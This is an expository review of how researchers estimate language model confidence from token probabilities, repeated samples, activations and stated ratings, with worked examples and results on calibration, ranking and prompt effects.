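# Separating answer-quality judgment from fluency signals in language model uncertainty

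## Ways of reading a language model's confidence

A language model's confidence is an estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Developers want a usable estimate so that systems can flag or withhold doubtful answers, because models write false statements (hallucinations) in the same assured prose as true ones. Researchers derive the estimate from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the agreement among repeated answers, the model's internal activations, or its reply when asked how sure it is. These four sources often give different estimates. The open question is whether the activations and the model's stated confidence contain a judgment of the answer that the other two sources lack.

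*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) includes the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" with the answer "James Monroe". The answer is wrong (Jefferson was third, Monroe fifth), but it is a president's name, as the question requires, so a model could well give those words a high probability. Repeated sampling could indicate lower confidence. In the paper's example, only one of the five sampled answers is Monroe; the others are Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington. If asked for the percentage chance that the answer is correct, the model might reply 90, or 40. A classifier trained on the model's activations might give the answer a low score even when the model replies 90.

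### Where the numbers come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. For example, "James" might have a token probability of 0.4, and "Monroe" might have one of 0.7 once "James" is in place. Sequence likelihood combines these token probabilities, either by multiplying them or by averaging them per token.

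Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that such probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of phrasing a claim. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model splits probability between them, so each may score low even when the model is certain of the fact. The agreement baseline (how often repeated samples give the same answer) and semantic entropy (the spread of the samples after grouping by meaning) are attempts to avoid this problem.

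Before it produces a token, a language model passes the text through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, or activation. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on examples whose outcome they already know, and the probe's output on a new answer is the probed confidence. Its meaning depends on the outcome they chose. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to predict either whether the answer was correct or how much confidence the model would state. They could decode both even at positions where changing the activations did not affect the stated confidence. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but does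 not show whether the model uses it.

Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals. Given a question and an answer in the prompt, the model states its confidence as a number or picks one of a set of categories. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range.

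P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, combines features of a stated rating and a token probability. The prompt presents a proposed answer and asks whether it is true or false, and the researcher reads the probability of the token for "true" before the model writes anything. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, sums the probabilities of the common spellings of "True", does the same for "False", and divides the "True" sum by the total. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) asks for a verdict of 0 or 1 and gets both stated confidence and P(True) from the reply, using the digit itself for the first and the probability of the digit 1 for the second.

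These signals overlap. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improved markedly on short-answer tasks when the prompt also listed five sampled answers, as in the Monroe example. If Jefferson appears twice in the list and Monroe once, the model can take that agreement into account, so P(True) in this format is no longer independent of the agreement baseline.

### Fluency and answer quality

A fluency signal reflects how easily or predictably the model produced the words, while an answer-quality judgment evaluates whether the answer is correct and fits the question. Sequence likelihood, the simplest fluency signal, still predicts correctness fairly well because true answers are often predictable. People write that Jefferson was the third president far more often than they write any particular falsehood on the subject, so a model trained to predict their text will tend to favour the true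 continuation. Where a misconception is popular, the model will tend to favour the false continuation for the same reason.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty. They took questions that a model consistently answered correctly, asked them again after a distracting preamble (for instance, a child wanting help with a school project), and collected the answers that became wrong. Correct answers still had higher certainty overall, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong ones were above the cut-off that best separated right from wrong. Such cases appeared with both token probability and semantic entropy as the measure of certainty. *HACK* (2025) reports a range of 9% to 43%. These are shares of the errors, and in the first study the prompts were chosen to provoke errors, so the figures do not estimate how often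 a model in ordinary use is certain and wrong.

A confidence signal can also reflect more than fluency without involving any judgment of the answer. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to state its confidence on arithmetic problems, using its average accuracy on each type of problem as the training label. They concede that this method may assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100", because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. A model could learn to predict such labels by recognising hard types of question, without checking its answers.

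The same doubt applies to P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", a classifier that Kadavath and colleagues trained to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They note that the classifier may be learning how hard questions are in general, a concern they could only partly address.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Decision neuroscience has a parallel debate about people and animals, and the language-model literature borrows its terms. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, express the positions mathematically. An observer must decide whether a stimulus is moving left (*d* = −1) or right (*d* = +1). The internal evidence, *X*<sub>act</sub>, equals *d* plus random noise, and the observer chooses "right" when it is positive. Confidence is the probability that the choice matches *d*, given all the information the observer has.

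In a first-order model the evidence that made the choice also supplies the confidence. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and both directions are equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives

P(right | *X*<sub>act</sub>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2*X*<sub>act</sub></sup>).

Given evidence of +0.3, the observer chooses "right" with confidence 0.65. If the evidence had favoured "left", it would have chosen "left", so its confidence can never fall below 0.5 and it can never conclude that it has just made a mistake.

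A second-order model adds a variable, *X*<sub>conf</sub>, which correlates with *X*<sub>act</sub> but has its own noise. The observer uses *X*<sub>conf</sub> and its own choice to estimate how likely that choice was to be right, much as it would for someone else's choice. Because the two variables can conflict, confidence can drop below 0.5. Error detection works best when *X*<sub>conf</sub> is precise, and disappears as the correlation approaches 1 because *X*<sub>conf</sub> then duplicates *X*<sub>act</sub>.

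Error detection alone does not prove the second-order account, because it can also arise in a postdecisional model, which Fleming and Daw describe, where evidence of the original kind keeps arriving after the choice. If the observer above chose "right" on +0.3 and then receives a second sample of −1.0, its confidence in "right" falls to about 0.20. Unlike the postdecisional model, the second-order model predicts that making the choice should itself inform the confidence rating, since the choice is a clue to the evidence behind it. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments in people that partly support this prediction. In both, ratings separated correct from incorrect choices more efficiently when information about the action was available, but the overall drop in confidence that the theory also predicts appeared in only one.

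The first-order account of language models holds that stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that generated the answer. The second-order account holds that the model uses a partly separate computation to evaluate how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare the two to recall and recognition, in that a person may fail to recall a name but still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. They argue that under greedy decoding a purely first-order system has no basis for detecting errors, because the chosen answer is by definition the one it favoured.

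That argument is stronger for two options than for free text. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the most likely token may have a probability of only 0.2, and a low likelihood is then a reasonable warning by itself. A better test is whether the model's doubts add information beyond likelihood. Gemma 3 27B does at least express some doubts. When the researchers showed it its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct, it confirmed 98% of the right ones and rejected about a third of the wrong ones. The group's abstention study describes its results as consistent with a second-order account, but does not claim that they rule out other explanations.

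### Ranking and calibration

To score any of these signals, researchers need a correctness label for each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. These labels can be wrong. Many studies assign them by comparing strings of text, which counts a synonym of the right answer as an error. Simhi and colleagues used a deliberately strict standard to filter out such doubtful cases, and discarded between 10% and 45% of their supposed hallucinations.

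The two most common measures of how well confidence scores work are AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. ECE sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy. The table shows both measures for five answers with invented scores.

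| Question and answer | Correct? | Raw score | Rescaled score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US president: Washington | yes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Remainder of 23 ÷ 4: 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Third US president: Monroe | no | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 952 − 55: 897 | yes | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Capital of Australia: Sydney | no | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
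| **ECE** | | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs. The raw score ranks the correct answer higher in every pair except the one where Monroe, a wrong answer, outranks 897, a correct one, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. To calculate the ECE, we split the answers into the top two and the other three. The top group has mean confidence 0.98 and accuracy 1, a gap of 0.02. The lower group has mean confidence 0.93 and accuracy one third, a gap of 0.60. Weighted by group size, the gaps average 0.37. Rescaling changes the scores but not their order, so it removes nearly all the calibration error without changing the AUROC. Because AUROC depends only on order, a signal can rank answers well even when its confidence values are all far too high.

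Overconfidence of this kind can be easy to fix. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that dividing the scores behind its probabilities by 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. Rescaling that preserves order cannot fix poor ranking, because Monroe would still rank above 897. Calibration and ranking can also favour different signals. On 7,227 trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than its stated confidence (AUROC for correctness of 0.76 versus 0.74) but were less well calibrated (calibration error of 0.20 versus 0.13).

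The constant score in the last column is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simulation of 100,000 questions, where always guessing the average accuracy gave an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. Another simulated estimator, which was given each question's difficulty but ignored the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.83 with an ECE of 0.01. An estimator can therefore do well on both measures without judging the answer at all.

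A high AUROC on one set of questions does not guarantee a high AUROC on another. Phalod compared P(True) with length-averaged likelihood as predictors of correctness. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886, against 0.555 for likelihood. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, the gap narrowed to 0.667 against 0.593, and for the much smaller TinyLlama, P(True) scored only 0.363. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the model tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones.

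### What a study predicts

Studies use these signals to predict one of three things: whether the answer is correct, whether the model will abstain, or what confidence it will state. Results for one do not carry over to another, though summaries often treat the three as the same.

Whether an answer is correct depends on the answer and the world, but whether a model abstains, or withholds its answer, also depends on how cautious the model is. When Kumaran and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, it got 63.7% right. When they let it abstain and the prompt advised that it was better to be safe than sorry, it withheld 56.6% of its answers. Accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%, and the share of all questions answered correctly fell to 30%. The model was plainly withholding many answers that it would have got right, so a signal could predict its abstentions very well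 and still predict its errors only moderately well.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared how well confidence measures predict abstention and correctness. Models answered a question and stated their confidence before they were told they could abstain. Stated confidence, given as a category, predicted abstention better than correctness in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. For token probability, the difference was near zero or negative in seven of the eight.

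Using stated confidence as a probe's target means studying the model's report and what goes into it. A probe that predicts the report perfectly also reproduces its mistakes. If the model's stated confidence in the answer "James Monroe" is 90%, the ideal probe returns 90%, whether or not that answer is correct.

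## Likelihood, entropy and agreement baselines

Stated or probed confidence adds information only if it improves on scores computed from token probabilities and repeated samples. Some of these scores depend heavily on how the model phrased its answer, while others compare the meanings of different answers. Using a weak score as the baseline makes any other signal look better.

### Scores from a single answer

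Product likelihood is the probability that sampling would produce exactly the observed string. For a question *x* and an answer with tokens *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>N</sub>, it is

P(*s* | *x*) = p(*s*<sub>1</sub> | *x*) × p(*s*<sub>2</sub> | *x*, *s*<sub>1</sub>) × … × p(*s*<sub>N</sub> | *x*, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>N−1</sub>).

A sequence's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so extra tokens can only lower it. Length-normalised likelihood compensates by taking the *N*th root for a sequence of *N* tokens, P(*s* | *x*)<sup>1/N</sup>, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Many benchmarks report its reciprocal, perplexity, or the logarithm of perplexity.

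The product and the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities can disagree sharply. An answer of two tokens with probability 0.5 each has a product of 0.25 and a mean of 0.5. An answer of six tokens with probability 0.8 each has a product of 0.26 and a mean of 0.8. The products are about equal, but the mean is much higher for the longer answer. The mean can be misleading because predictable filler raises it. If a one-token answer has probability 0.5 and the model adds three tokens with probability 1, the product stays at 0.5 but the mean rises to 0.84, although the model's confidence in the fact has not changed.

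In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out that normalising by length has little theoretical justification and assumes that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. In their experiments, normalising made a large difference on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about supplied passages with answers of varying length, but no difference on TriviaQA, where most answers are a word or a short phrase.

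Minimum token probability scores an answer by its least likely token, on the assumption that an answer is no more reliable than its most doubtful word. In the earlier "James Monroe" example (0.4 and 0.7), the product is 0.28, the geometric mean 0.53 and the minimum 0.4. Adding filler cannot raise the minimum. But the least likely token may reflect a choice of phrasing. "James" could have a low probability just because the model might have begun with "The third president was".

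Token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose. At position *i* it is

H<sub>i</sub> = −Σ<sub>v</sub> p(*v* | *x*, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>i−1</sub>) log p(*v* | *x*, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>i−1</sub>),

where *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.5. If a single rival has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If five rivals have 0.1 each, it is 1.50, although the likelihood of the chosen token is the same. To score a whole answer, researchers average the entropies or take the largest. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, found in preliminary tests that the largest worked noticeably better than the average. Either way, the rivals may be synonyms, in which case high entropy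 reflects indecision about words and not about facts.

### Scores from repeated answers

The agreement baseline depends on what counts as the same answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and produces the samples "Paris", "Paris", "Paris, France", "It is Paris" and "Lyon". The agreement for "Paris" is 2/5 if we compare exact strings and 4/5 if we compare meanings.

Semantic entropy applies the same grouping to the whole set of samples. If p(*c* | *x*) is the probability that an answer has meaning *c*, then

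SE(*x*) = −Σ<sub>c</sub> p(*c* | *x*) log p(*c* | *x*).

For the five samples, the entropy over strings is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.33 nats. Over meanings it is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

Kuhn and colleagues grouped the answers using a small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, the model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Its mistakes directly affect the score. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The paper's grouping method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998"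 and so registered uncertainty where there was probably none.

The Paris calculation counts each sample equally, a method Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy. They introduced it for GPT-4, which did not then expose its token probabilities, and found that it performed about as well as the original version. The original adds up the likelihoods of the strings in each group, so fluency still has some effect on the score. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that unimportant words still influence it too much.

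The two papers also estimate the sum differently. The 2023 estimator averages −log p(*c* | *x*) over the groups with equal weight, whereas the 2024 estimator weights each group by its probability. For two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the first gives 1.20 and the second 0.33, so scores from the two papers are not interchangeable.

Grouping answers by meaning helps predict correctness. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over strings. Much of the benefit may come from simply counting meanings. In Kuhn and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment, Meta's 30-billion-parameter OPT model gave an average of 1.89 distinct answers out of ten when it was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. That count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA (0.66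 against 0.77).

Semantic entropy has one value per question, whereas agreement has one value per answer. In the example, semantic entropy is 0.50 nats whether the system returns "Paris" or "Lyon", but agreement is 4/5 for "Paris" and 1/5 for "Lyon". This difference matters little when the system returns the majority answer, as it usually will at low sampling temperatures. When the system returns a minority answer, semantic entropy is no higher than it would be for the majority answer.

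Both scores mostly do not measure fluency, since they compare the content of answers, but they do not check whether that content is true. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to wrong answers that change with the random seed, which they call confabulations. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes name the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and at other times G12D. A model that has learned a misconception repeats it in every sample. If all five samples name Sydney as Australia's capital, agreement is 1 and entropy is 0, even though the answer is wrong.

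| Baseline | What it measures | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Product likelihood | Probability of the exact string | Phrasing, rare words, length |
| Length-normalised likelihood | Typical token probability | Phrasing, rare words, predictable filler |
| Minimum token probability | The least likely token | One unusual word or opening |
| Token entropy | Spread over possible next tokens | Synonyms, order in which facts appear |
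| Agreement between strings | Share of samples with identical text | Phrasing |
| Agreement between meanings | Share of samples with the same content | Grouping errors |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings for the question | Grouping errors, string likelihoods in the original version |

If stated confidence improves on likelihood, the gain could come from information about content that agreement already supplies. A comparison with likelihood alone cannot rule this out.

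### Removing wording from likelihood

Another approach keeps the token probabilities but removes the part due to wording. This avoids generating repeated samples, which is usually the most compute-intensive step in measuring agreement or semantic entropy.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied the problem in multiple-choice tests, where a model's choice is the option with the highest likelihood. In one question, a human wants to submerge himself in water and the options for what he should use are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but "Bathtub", a more common way to express the idea, takes up much of the available probability even though it is not on the list. The correct option can then score below a wrong but common word.

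Their correction divides each option's probability by the probability it would have in the same format without the question:

PMI<sub>DC</sub> = log [P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral text)].

PMI<sub>DC</sub> (domain conditional pointwise mutual information) divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral text, which for CommonsenseQA is "? the answer is:". Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Cup" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.0005 after the neutral text, while "Whirlpool bath" has 0.0004 and 0.000002. "Cup" has the higher likelihood, but the question makes it only four times as probable. It makes "Whirlpool bath" 200 times as probable, so the right answer gets the higher PMI<sub>DC</sub> score.

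With the largest GPT-3 model, scoring by this ratio raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while length normalisation raised it to 77.2%. These figures measure how well a score chooses among options for one question, not how well it ranks answers to different questions by how likely they are to be correct. The ratio removes the penalty for rarity but not the effect of an answer's association with the question, so "Monroe" could still score well as the third president.

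Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) for checking individual claims in longer texts. They distinguish uncertainty about which kind of claim comes next, about how to word it, and about its content. Only the last is relevant to whether the claim is true. For a generated word *w*,

CCP(*w*) = probability of words with the same meaning as *w* / probability of words that make the same kind of claim.

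A model completing the sentence "She took her degree in painting" might give "painting" a probability of 0.30 after "in", "art" 0.20, "sculpture" 0.10 and "1990" 0.40 (again invented). If "art" is an acceptable paraphrase here, CCP is (0.30 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.83, while the likelihood of "painting" is only 0.30. CCP excludes "1990" because a year would start a different kind of claim. Only "sculpture" lowers CCP, because it would contradict the sentence.

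In practice, a natural language inference model compares the original text with versions that swap the word for each likely alternative. Alternatives that imply the original count as having the same meaning, those that contradict it count as rival claims of the same kind, and the calculation ignores the rest. A claim's score is the product of its word scores, with function words such as "the" set to 1.

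On generated biographies, CCP detected unsupported claims better than the token-probability baselines for seven models and in four languages. In a biography of Madonna, it flagged a claim that gave the wrong number of awards, while product likelihood flagged a true claim. CCP uses another model's judgments of meaning to determine which probabilities count, so it is not a pure fluency signal. Like semantic entropy, it does not flag a false claim when the model assigns little probability to any competing claim.

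### Results in a recent benchmark

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 scores on four tasks. The first task is to predict whether a short factual answer is wrong. The second is to predict whether a long answer will get a low rating for factual support and coverage. The third is to detect statements that a supplied document does not support, even if they are true. The fourth tests the prediction of abstention, where the task is to predict whether the model will fail to reject a question about something that does not exist. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three models.

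| Score | Short answers | Long answers | Supplied document | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product likelihood | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| CCP | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
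| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Semantic entropy did not beat product likelihood on any task. The earlier papers compared semantic entropy with entropy over sampled strings, not with the likelihood of the answer itself, so this result does not contradict them. On short answers, where the target is only correctness, product likelihood, CCP and the count of meanings performed almost equally well. The questions were hard, and the models correctly answered only 7% to 14% of those evaluated.

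Product likelihood's large lead over the normalised version on the last two tasks may be partly due to length, since token count alone did at least as well there. CCP improved on product likelihood by 0.06 on long answers and nonexistent things, but was slightly worse at detecting unsupported statements.

Pointwise mutual information did poorly throughout. The version in this benchmark removes the question without substituting neutral text. Holtzman and colleagues avoided this because the resulting probabilities varied wildly, so the poor result is stronger evidence against this version than against theirs.

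No baseline was dependable across tasks. For a given model, the scores' rankings on different tasks were barely correlated, with an average Kendall's tau of about 0.1 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Agnimo and colleagues judged CCP and a hybrid score to be the best compromise. The hybrid multiplies the negative log of product likelihood by the dissimilarity of repeated samples. Its AUROC on short answers was 0.73, just 0.02 above likelihood alone. They tested only Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, because the human annotations for the supplied-document task cover responses from those models. The results may differ for much stronger models.

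### The same answer after different prompts

The same answer can have a different likelihood after a bare question than after the prompt that produced it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much this affects comparisons between likelihood and stated confidence. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU), for a total of 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each.

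The researchers asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then placed the same guess after different text and calculated its length-normalised likelihood each time, keeping the stated confidence and correctness label fixed. Any change in how well likelihood predicted correctness therefore came from the text before the answer.

Likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.568 for correctness when measured after a bare question, and 0.757 when measured in the prompt that had generated the answer. Stated confidence was the same in both comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.702, so it ranked answers much better than likelihood in the first and worse in the second. Switching from the bare question to the generating prompt raised the AUROC of likelihood in all 20 settings, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 17. The switch also changed which signal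 ranked answers better in 13 settings, but the intervals were narrow enough to confirm the reversal in only eight. A simple rescaling of the likelihoods cannot explain a change in AUROC.

To find which part of the prompt was responsible, Kim and Kang added the instructions in steps and put either "Answer:" or "Guess:" right before the answer. The table shows the resulting AUROC of likelihood.

| Prompt | After "Answer:" | After "Guess:" |
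|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the improvement came with the plain instruction to give a short guess. Asking for a probability did not improve the ranking, so it cannot explain why the token probabilities became more informative.

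This is probably because the bare question leaves the form of the reply open. If a chat model is about to write "The capital of France is Paris", the one-word reply "Paris" has a low probability even if the model reliably answers the question correctly. The instruction specifies the form, so the reply's probability depends more on its content. Consistent with this, the instruction raised the average likelihood after "Answer:" from 0.185 to 0.562.

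Likelihood also does better when it is computed in the prompt that generated the answers. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers using only the short-guess instruction. For these answers, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.775 in the prompt that produced them, 0.730 in the full confidence prompt and 0.573 after a bare question. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.708.

These numbers matter for claims that stated confidence contains extra information, because almost any informative signal will appear to add something to a baseline of 0.568, which is barely better than chance. The wide gap Phalod found between likelihood and P(True) on ARC-Challenge may likewise reflect the prompt as well as the model. Even when likelihood has the higher AUROC, stated confidence may not be redundant, because the two signals could fail on different questions. Kim and Kang evaluated the signals separately and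 did not test them together, for instance in a regression.

Calibration also changed, although mean calibration error was almost identical after the bare question (0.309) and in the generating prompt (0.308). The average likelihood rose from 0.149 to 0.732. It was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, but above it in all 20 in the generating prompt. A threshold for withholding answers that works in one prompt will therefore fail in the other.

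The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, up to Qwen2.5-72B. It was less consistent in base models, which have had no instruction training. The AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings, and many replies were unusable because they weren't in the requested format. When the models chose among lettered options, the AUROC gap between the signals moved by only 0.043 on average, and the same signal was always better. The bare prompt in that test already asked for a letter only, which fits the explanation based on the form of the reply. The study covers short English answers without prior reasoning, so the size of the effect for long answers or reasoning models is unknown.

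Lettered options and fixed labels raise a similar problem. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the raw probability of the model's chosen label with the same probability divided by the total for all valid labels. The raw probability also falls when the model might start its reply with some other word. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, switching between the two measures changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B on a sentiment task, the error fell from 0.891 to 0.066.

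Published comparisons often leave out details of the prompt. Kim and Kang examined 12 studies that compare stated confidence with scores based on probabilities or samples. The studies covered 15 such scores but fully specified the prompt for only 11. Six of those 11 scores came from prompts that did not ask for confidence, and five came from prompts that did.

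## How to measure what one confidence signal adds to another

Two confidence signals with the same AUROC may be near duplicates, or they may catch different errors. Scoring each signal separately, as Kim and Kang did, cannot distinguish these possibilities. The usual approach is to predict the outcome from one signal, predict it again from both, and measure the improvement. But an improvement does not show that the second signal contains a new kind of information. Every signal is an imperfect measurement, so a second measurement of the same thing can also improve the prediction.

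### Variance partitioning

Variance partitioning divides up R², the share of the variance in an outcome that a set of predictions accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is the outcome, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the mean outcome. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always predicting the mean gives 0.

To compare signals A and B, a researcher fits three regressions: one on A alone, one on B alone, and one on both. R² should be computed on answers not used for fitting, because adding a predictor never lowers R² on the data used to fit the model, so even a column of random numbers appears to help. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the answers into five groups, fits the regression on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been predicted once.

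Suppose the held-out R² is 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.34 for both. Subtraction then gives three parts:

- unique to A: 0.34 − 0.10 = 0.24
- unique to B: 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04
- shared: 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.34 = 0.06

The parts add up to 0.34. B explains a tenth of the variance by itself, but more than half of that duplicates A.

Three signals require seven regressions, which split the explained variance into seven parts. *Emotion and expertise* gives an example from music psychology, predicting how positive a piece sounds to listeners. Three musical features explained 83% of the variance in the ratings. Of that explained variance, 39% was unique to mode (major or minor), 15% to attack rate (how fast the notes come) and 3% to pitch height. Another 40% was shared between mode and attack rate, so the unique part of each understates how well it predicts by itself. Two of the other shared parts were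 negative, at −2% and −3%.

A share of variance cannot literally be negative. The number means that two signals explain more together than the sum of what they explain separately, which statisticians call suppression. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* gives the regression weight of a signal in terms of correlations. For standardised variables,

β<sub>A</sub> = (r<sub>AY</sub> − r<sub>BY</sub> r<sub>AB</sub>) / (1 − r<sub>AB</sub>²),

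and likewise for B. R² is then β<sub>A</sub> r<sub>AY</sub> + β<sub>B</sub> r<sub>BY</sub>.

For example, let A be the logarithm of product likelihood and B the length of the answer. Suppose likelihood correlates 0.5 with correctness and −0.6 with length, while length has no correlation with correctness. The regression weights are then 0.78 for likelihood and 0.47 for length, and R² is 0.39. Likelihood alone explains 0.25 of the variance in correctness and length alone explains none, so the shared part is 0.25 + 0 − 0.39 = −0.14. Adding length improves the prediction because the regression can correct for likelihood being lower for long answers. A signal can therefore make a unique contribution even if it is uncorrelated with correctness.

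The unique part can also be negative on held-out data if the larger model overfits. Kumaran and colleagues set such values to zero in their study of stated confidence. This biases an average over many results upwards, because it removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones.

### Yes/no outcomes

Correctness and abstention are yes/no outcomes, for which researchers usually use logistic regression. It turns a weighted sum of the signals into a probability:

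P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(b₀ + b<sub>A</sub>A + b<sub>B</sub>B)</sup>).

The log-likelihood, ℓ, measures how well such a model fits the data. It is the sum, over all answers, of the log of the probability that the regression gave to the actual label, and is unrelated to sequence likelihood. Two models are nested if one has all of the other's predictors plus at least one more. For example, the model with only A is nested in the model with A and B.

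The likelihood-ratio test compares nested models using 2(ℓ<sub>both</sub> − ℓ<sub>A</sub>). If B adds nothing, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per added signal, so for one signal it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. McFadden R², defined as 1 − ℓ/ℓ<sub>0</sub>, expresses the fit on a scale similar to ordinary R². Here ℓ<sub>0</sub> is the log-likelihood of a model that gives every answer the same probability.

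The likelihood-ratio test measures the strength of the evidence that B adds something, while the gain in McFadden R² measures how much it adds. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them right, so ℓ<sub>0</sub> is 1,000 × ln 0.5 = −693. If ℓ is −600 with A and −590 with both signals, the test statistic is 20 and the *p*-value is below 0.0001, but McFadden R² rises only from 0.134 to 0.149. With 100 answers and the same fit per answer, the gain in McFadden R² would be identical, but the statistic would be 2, which is not significant.

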